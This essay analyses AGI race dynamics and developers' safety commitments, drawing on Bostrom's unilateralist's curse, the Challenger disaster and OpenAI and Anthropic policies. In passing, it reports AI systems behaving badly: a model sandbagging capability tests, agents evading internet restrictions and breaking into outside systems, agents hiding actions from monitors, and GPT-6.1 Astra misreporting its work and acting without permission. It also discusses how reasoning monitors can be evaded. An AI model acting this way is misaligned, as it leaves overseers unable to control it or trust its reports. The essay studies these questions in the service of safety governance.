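Somebody may build an AGI too early even if all developers want only what is best for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a certain action alone. Each member estimates the action's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

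Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single member would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member goes ahead is about 50% with four members and 82% with ten, even though none of them is biased or selfish.

If ten developers estimate the risk of the same non-robust design, the first to build it will probably be one that underestimated the risk. Each developer can correct for this without talking to the others by assuming that they all judged building it to be bad, and going ahead only if it would still be worthwhile. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a member of a group of two should act only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it exceeds 1.

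Developers read the same research and train similar models, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. This makes the numbers in the example too high. On the other hand, developers also want money and prestige, which the example leaves out.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the proposed remedy of discouraging people from acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection is reasonable for most inventions but weaker for AGI, because history can't include a unilateral act that killed everyone. The curse can also work in the opposite direction. If an agreement to wait needs every major country to sign, the country most pessimistic about the agreement can block it.

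### How long a leader can wait

A developer that is ahead can use its lead to pause for safety work without letting a rival overtake it. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and that the leader is only a few months ahead. So no company on its own can choose the five-year wait in the first table.

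Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, thinks safety very likely requires either one organisation that can build AGI several years before anyone else, or several that are all cautious and avoid putting pressure on each other. He contrasts having three years to work on alignment after reaching AGI with having six months. If research halves the risk each year, a risk of 20% falls to 14% in six months and 2.5% in three years. If research removes only 10% of the remaining risk each year, the risk is still about 15% after three years.

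The leader may lose some of that time. Its researchers could leak the technology by accident or on purpose, or quarrel and take it to another company. Technical problems can use up the rest. In *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* (2022), Soares expects the difficulties of aligning the first AGI to be many and varied. He therefore thinks a developer needs strict secrecy to keep its lead, and probably needs to have spent the preceding years steering towards designs that are easier to align. He expects any attempt to align systems as opaque as those of 2022 to fail.

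On this view, extra months at the end do little to help a company that has built the wrong kind of system. Soares is more pessimistic than most researchers, and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. One reader objected that he simply assumed an early rogue AGI would defeat humanity. But his point about leads applies even if the risk is much lower, because any plan to use a lead to work on safety fails if the lead disappears first.

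### Anthropic's changed promise

In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's commitments had "held up pretty well" so far. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

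A serious argument supports the change. If Anthropic stops and a less careful company takes its place, people face the same danger or a greater one, and Anthropic loses its influence over what happens next. In the calculation, its pause would then hardly reduce the risk from AI, because that risk would come back as part of h.

However, the new rule closely resembles the leader's strategy in the race model, where safety increases with the lead. If several companies are within a few months of each other and all follow such a rule, none will pause, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. Someone also has to judge whether a lead is significant, and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to decide that it isn't.

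### Slowing down together

Joint pauses are meant to let companies stop without falling behind their competitors. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. But the scheme depends on tests that find dangerous capabilities reliably, and a model that underperformed on purpose could prevent the pause.

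Support for preparing such a slowdown grew quickly in 2026. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared governments trying to keep up with AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking for the ability to "pace" AI development. thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

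According to a report by IFP, an American think tank, the letter claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. It calls on the United States government to develop that option through international coordination, but not for an immediate halt. IFP recommends that the government use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

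Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

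Governments had agreed to much less by early October. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and Trump said around the same time that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

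Coordination changes the calculation only if it changes h. Suppose h is 3% a year, of which 0.5% comes from causes unrelated to AI and 2.5% from rivals' unsafe systems. The table shows the total risk of waiting five years for a robust design that itself carries a 2% risk.

| Effect of an agreement on the risk from rivals | Total yearly risk, h | Total risk of waiting five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 15.8% |
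| Halves it | 1.75% | 10.3% |
| Removes it | 0.5% | 4.4% |

If an agreement removed the risk from rivals, a non-robust design with a 10% risk would go from being the better choice to the worse one. If it only halved that risk, the two options would be almost equal. The September measures don't limit how quickly anyone trains more capable models, so a developer has little reason to use a lower figure for h. For now, the measures mainly raise hopes that a lower figure will be justified later. Outside evaluators could help justify one, because rivals are more likely to keep to an agreement if they can see that others are doing so.

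A real agreement to pause could also increase some risks, and Bostrom lists several. Work might move to secret programmes, to the military or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so capability would jump when the pause ended. A temporary halt might become permanent, and enforcing it might require oppressive powers. He sees more promise in a short, limited deal. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were near, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

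Such a deal would probably not last long enough for anyone to find a design that is robust at every scale. It would be more useful to developers who follow Shah's approach and need time to test and repair their methods before the next increase in capability. MIRI wants governments to stop the work until it is safe, which would allow a much longer wait, but governments would have to enforce the halt for as long as the research took.

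## What choosing knowingly requires

MIRI, Shah and Leike disagree about whether anyone should build an AGI that is not robust to scale, but all three could accept Garrabrant's second claim, that people who build one should at least realise it. Garrabrant didn't say what realising it involves, and a developer may have only a general awareness of a weakness. When OpenAI paused some work on its models in August 2026, Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman was clearly aware of the problem, but two people at OpenAI could study the same model and feel differently about whether its capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment.

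One critic has asked AI companies to publish their criteria before they judge a model. A company that writes its criteria after the model is finished can choose ones that the model meets.

### What the developer writes down

The if-then commitment is the closest existing thing to an explicit acceptance. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes it as a developer's promise to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that consumers couldn't easily get it to do so. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on this commitment.

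For an explicit acceptance, the developer has to state X and Y, and also say why it believes the safeguards work up to the limit, what it expects to go wrong beyond it, how anyone would notice the limit approaching, what would happen then, and who would decide. The table gives example answers, with invented figures, for a coding agent whose safety depends on a monitor that reads its written reasoning.

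| What the developer records | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Capability range | Without written reasoning, the agent has a 50% time horizon of no more than 2 minutes |
| Evidence | The monitor caught all 300 violations that testers planted, including some by models trained to hide their reasoning |
| Expected failure outside the range | The agent completes a harmful task that would take a professional four hours, and writes nothing suspicious |
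| Sign that the limit is near | The time horizon reaches 1 minute, or the monitor misses three of the next 300 planted violations |
| Action | Software stops the agent at once, and it stays off until developers have repeated the tests |
| Who decides | A named person outside the project can keep it off, and only the board can overrule that person, in writing |

The limit may look strangely low, since two minutes is far less than four hours. But a model sometimes completes tasks much longer than its 50% time horizon. Suppose the odds of success are even at the horizon h and halve each time the task doubles in length. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

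1/(1 + t/h).

The agent would complete the four-hour task 0.8% of the time with a horizon of 2 minutes, 5.9% with 15 minutes, and 14% with 40 minutes. Researchers estimate that GPT-6 Astra's horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, so a developer could not honestly sign this record for Astra. The developer would also need other safeguards, or would have to show that the harmful tasks it worries about are much harder than their length suggests.

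A monitor that missed 1% of violations would catch all 300 in the test only about 5% of the time, so a perfect result is fairly good evidence that the monitor misses less than 1%. But this applies only to violations like the ones the testers planted. A change in the model's architecture could also make the results irrelevant, so the record should expire when the architecture changes.

Developers will also fail to predict some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared while staff were using a model trained for long tasks, and that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it learned, and then restored limited access. A developer can allow for such surprises by treating any kind of failure not on its list as a sign that the system has left its range.

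The recorded action needs a time limit. When an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the recorded action had been only "stop the run", that delayed response would have met the requirement just as an immediate one would.

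### Counting the judgements that something is probably fine

Demski wanted developers to keep "it's probably fine" out of any real argument for safety. He thought they should instead estimate the probability or specify what further research could make them confident enough. If they can't do either, they should at least count how many such judgements they have allowed themselves. He wanted this partly because he thought people without such a culture tend to slide into doing whatever they can get away with.

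Counting is useful even when nobody knows how the judgements are related. The chance that at least one of them is wrong can't be more than the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, whether or not they are independent. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes the count fairly easy. Its argument concerns an AI trained by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and a developer using it would have to defend four claims:

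- Training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
- In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate will not drift above a stated level during deployment, while the system continues to train.
- The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The sketch also assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. If each of these five statements had a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as 25%. To keep the total below 1%, the developer would need the five chances to average less than 0.2%. Few people could defend a figure that small for a claim about what training does to a neural network.

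A developer might invent the figure. NASA managers did something similar before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly one in 100. The managers followed the letter of Demski's norm by giving a number, but almost no evidence supported that number.

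### How NASA accepted a known flaw

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its rocket boosters had let hot gas escape. Engineers had known about damage to rings of this kind since the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no such damage.

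In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules. After a flight with damaged O-rings, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. When a later flight came back with worse damage, they revised what they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of the problem and then regularly waived the restriction.

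The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer recommended against flying below 12°C, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA's managers challenged them, and the manufacturer's managers overruled them. It was about 2°C at launch. The commission later found that all four flights with joints at 17°C or below had suffered ring damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above. NASA already had these figures, but nobody had set them out together that night.

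All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, but that record gave less assurance than it seemed to. If the chance of disaster had been 12% on every flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened about 5% of the time. An AI developer that has released a series of models without a catastrophe has similarly weak evidence of safety, and the evidence is weaker still if each model is more capable than the last.

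NASA had recorded the flaw, the analysis and the approvals, so on paper it had come close to explicitly accepting the risk. But managers could widen the range they accepted each time new damage appeared. They also expected the engineers to prove that a cold launch was unsafe, when those who wanted to launch should have had to show that it was safe. A developer can guard against both problems by setting in advance the conditions that would end its acceptance of the risk, and by requiring those who want to continue to supply new evidence.

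Revising a limit isn't always a bad sign. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted in August that its safety rulebook was out of date and began rewriting it after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. OpenAI tightened its restrictions at the same time, whereas NASA had kept loosening its standard for acceptable damage.

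### Whether awareness makes the system safer

Knowing that a system is not robust to scale reduces the risk only to the extent that the developer sets a rule for when to stop and follows it. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of leaving its intended capability range and causing a catastrophe. If the developer knows this but does nothing about it, the risk is still 20%. If a warning would come in time in 80% of those cases, and the developer always stopped when warned, the risk would fall to 4%. If the developer obeyed only half of the warnings, the risk would be 12%.

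It also gives outsiders something to check. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several new weaknesses. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had been relying on that monitoring, so the finding was directly relevant to its evidence for safety. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

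The same invented figures also show how a stopping rule can do harm. A developer that would refuse a 20% risk might go ahead if it believed the rule would reduce the risk to 4%. If it then obeyed only half the warnings, the world would face a 12% risk that the developer would not otherwise have created. Someone who already wants to build the system has a reason to be optimistic about how well people will obey the rule.

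A candid developer may also be harder to criticise. One commenter on Garrabrant's post complained that writers who acknowledge objections to their argument at the start make it unfairly awkward for anyone to reply "Yeah, but the criticisms", and he wanted people to give that reply more often. Similarly, a critic who points out that an AGI design fails at higher capability may be told that the developers already know. A detailed record makes that answer less effective, because the critic can ask why the limit is 2 minutes instead of 1, or whether the last set of tests was hard enough.

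### Accepting a risk on behalf of other people

Challenger's crew had agreed to fly and knew that spaceflight was dangerous, but nobody told them that engineers had objected to the launch the night before. Most of the people an AGI would endanger haven't agreed to any of the risk. If a developer accepts a 1% risk of human extinction when eight billion people are alive, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, almost all of them outside the company.

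Asking everyone individually is impossible, and societies don't usually require it. Drivers endanger pedestrians without their permission. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that people have a provisional right not to be put at risk by others, who may override it only when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic arguably meets this condition because pedestrians also benefit from it, can vote on speed limits, and can claim compensation if a car hits them.

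An AGI developer would find the condition much harder to meet. Nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction, and most of the world's population can't vote on American or Chinese rules. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, distinguishes two sorts of damage from AI experiments. Some interference with outside systems would be acceptable if OpenAI could afford to pay for the harm and did pay, but a risk of unbounded damage might be very different. On this view, a company may decide by itself to accept some risks to others, but probably not the risk of losing control of an AGI.

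Developers often answer that a less careful rival would impose the same risk if they stopped. If this is true, they add less risk by continuing. But it doesn't give them the authority to accept that risk for everyone else, just as other people's speeding doesn't entitle a driver to speed through a village.

Bostrom's figures make the issue less one-sided, because many of the people who die each day might have wanted superintelligence sooner, and nobody asked them about waiting either. But a developer with a financial interest in one side can't settle that conflict fairly. Haggstrom's test, the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, would be fairer, though no institution exists to measure that consent.

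Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI has guardrails approved by a third party. His filing relies partly on OpenAI's admissions that it doesn't fully know how its product works and that the technology could threaten human survival. thezvi was unsure whether the case had merit. Whatever the court decides, the filing gives companies a reason to write down less about the risks they accept, unless a law requires such records or limits how opponents can use them.

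### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Of the documents companies now produce, the safety case comes closest to an explicit acceptance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case's claim is limited to a given context. That context could include a capability range, along with the tools and users the developer has in mind.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI is in effect conceding that evidence from one level may not carry over to the next.

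The guidelines cover much of what an acceptance needs. Developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that they should also have a live monitor that can alert someone on duty and pause the run automatically, and storage that nobody can alter afterwards. Automated graders are not allowed to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded or penalised for that reasoning might learn to hide its plans. Developers must also describe the remaining risks and record dissent, partly through "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and try to explain why.

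Under the guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve a run, and all three work for the company. In July, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models. It may, but it also means the head of safety reports to someone who has research to deliver. thezvi would give the board and technical staff a veto as well, and would count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

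The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company. On 18 November, OpenAI filled some of this gap with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review their conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This puts the decision closer to people outside the project, though "may" leaves open how often this happens.

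OpenAI had resumed frontier training on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines. Before training resumed, teams of agents had tried to break out of the new restrictions and found flaws for the company to fix. The resumed training had no live internet access.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it announced that it would not, because the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in alignment tests. The new model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

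OpenAI gave up a planned product in this case, which is better evidence of a working limit than a promise would be. But the limit applied to the model's behaviour, not its capability. Mint reported that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. Persistence can therefore make a model more useful and also lead it to exceed the limits its users set.

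The company's own staff ran the tests and made the decision. The company still hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. Altman described the decision as a normal part of developing products, and it may well have been, since customers dislike an agent that misreports its work. A dangerous model that customers liked would be a harder test of the same process.

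### Who is bound by a stated limit

Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR has examined Anthropic's evidence on the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Anthropic now promises to pause only when it has a significant lead, so it could cross the threshold and still train another model.

| Practice | Is a capability limit stated? | Who checks it? | Does crossing it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
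| OpenAI's training guidelines | Partly; thresholds block a run, for example when a model recognises tests | Three senior OpenAI employees | Only under the company's own rules |
| OpenAI's reviews before each stage | No fixed limit; reviewers judge each model's protections | OpenAI staff, sometimes with a board committee | A model must pass to advance, under the company's own rules |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Yes, but measurements can't show clearly which side of it the company is on | Anthropic, with some outside review | Not to pause, unless Anthropic has a significant lead |
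| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No; the bar concerned honesty and staying within scope | OpenAI's safety staff | It stopped the release, by the company's choice |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in September and released it anyway, with stronger protections. Reaching that level changed the conditions of release, much as an if-then commitment is meant to.

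Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could eventually check such limits from outside each company. Laws in California and the European Union already impose some duties, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks under them. Its procedures apply to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, when the danger is that they might get around human oversight. They largely exclude models still in training, although the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had not yet been released. In September, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and said the company would support state laws until Congress passed them.
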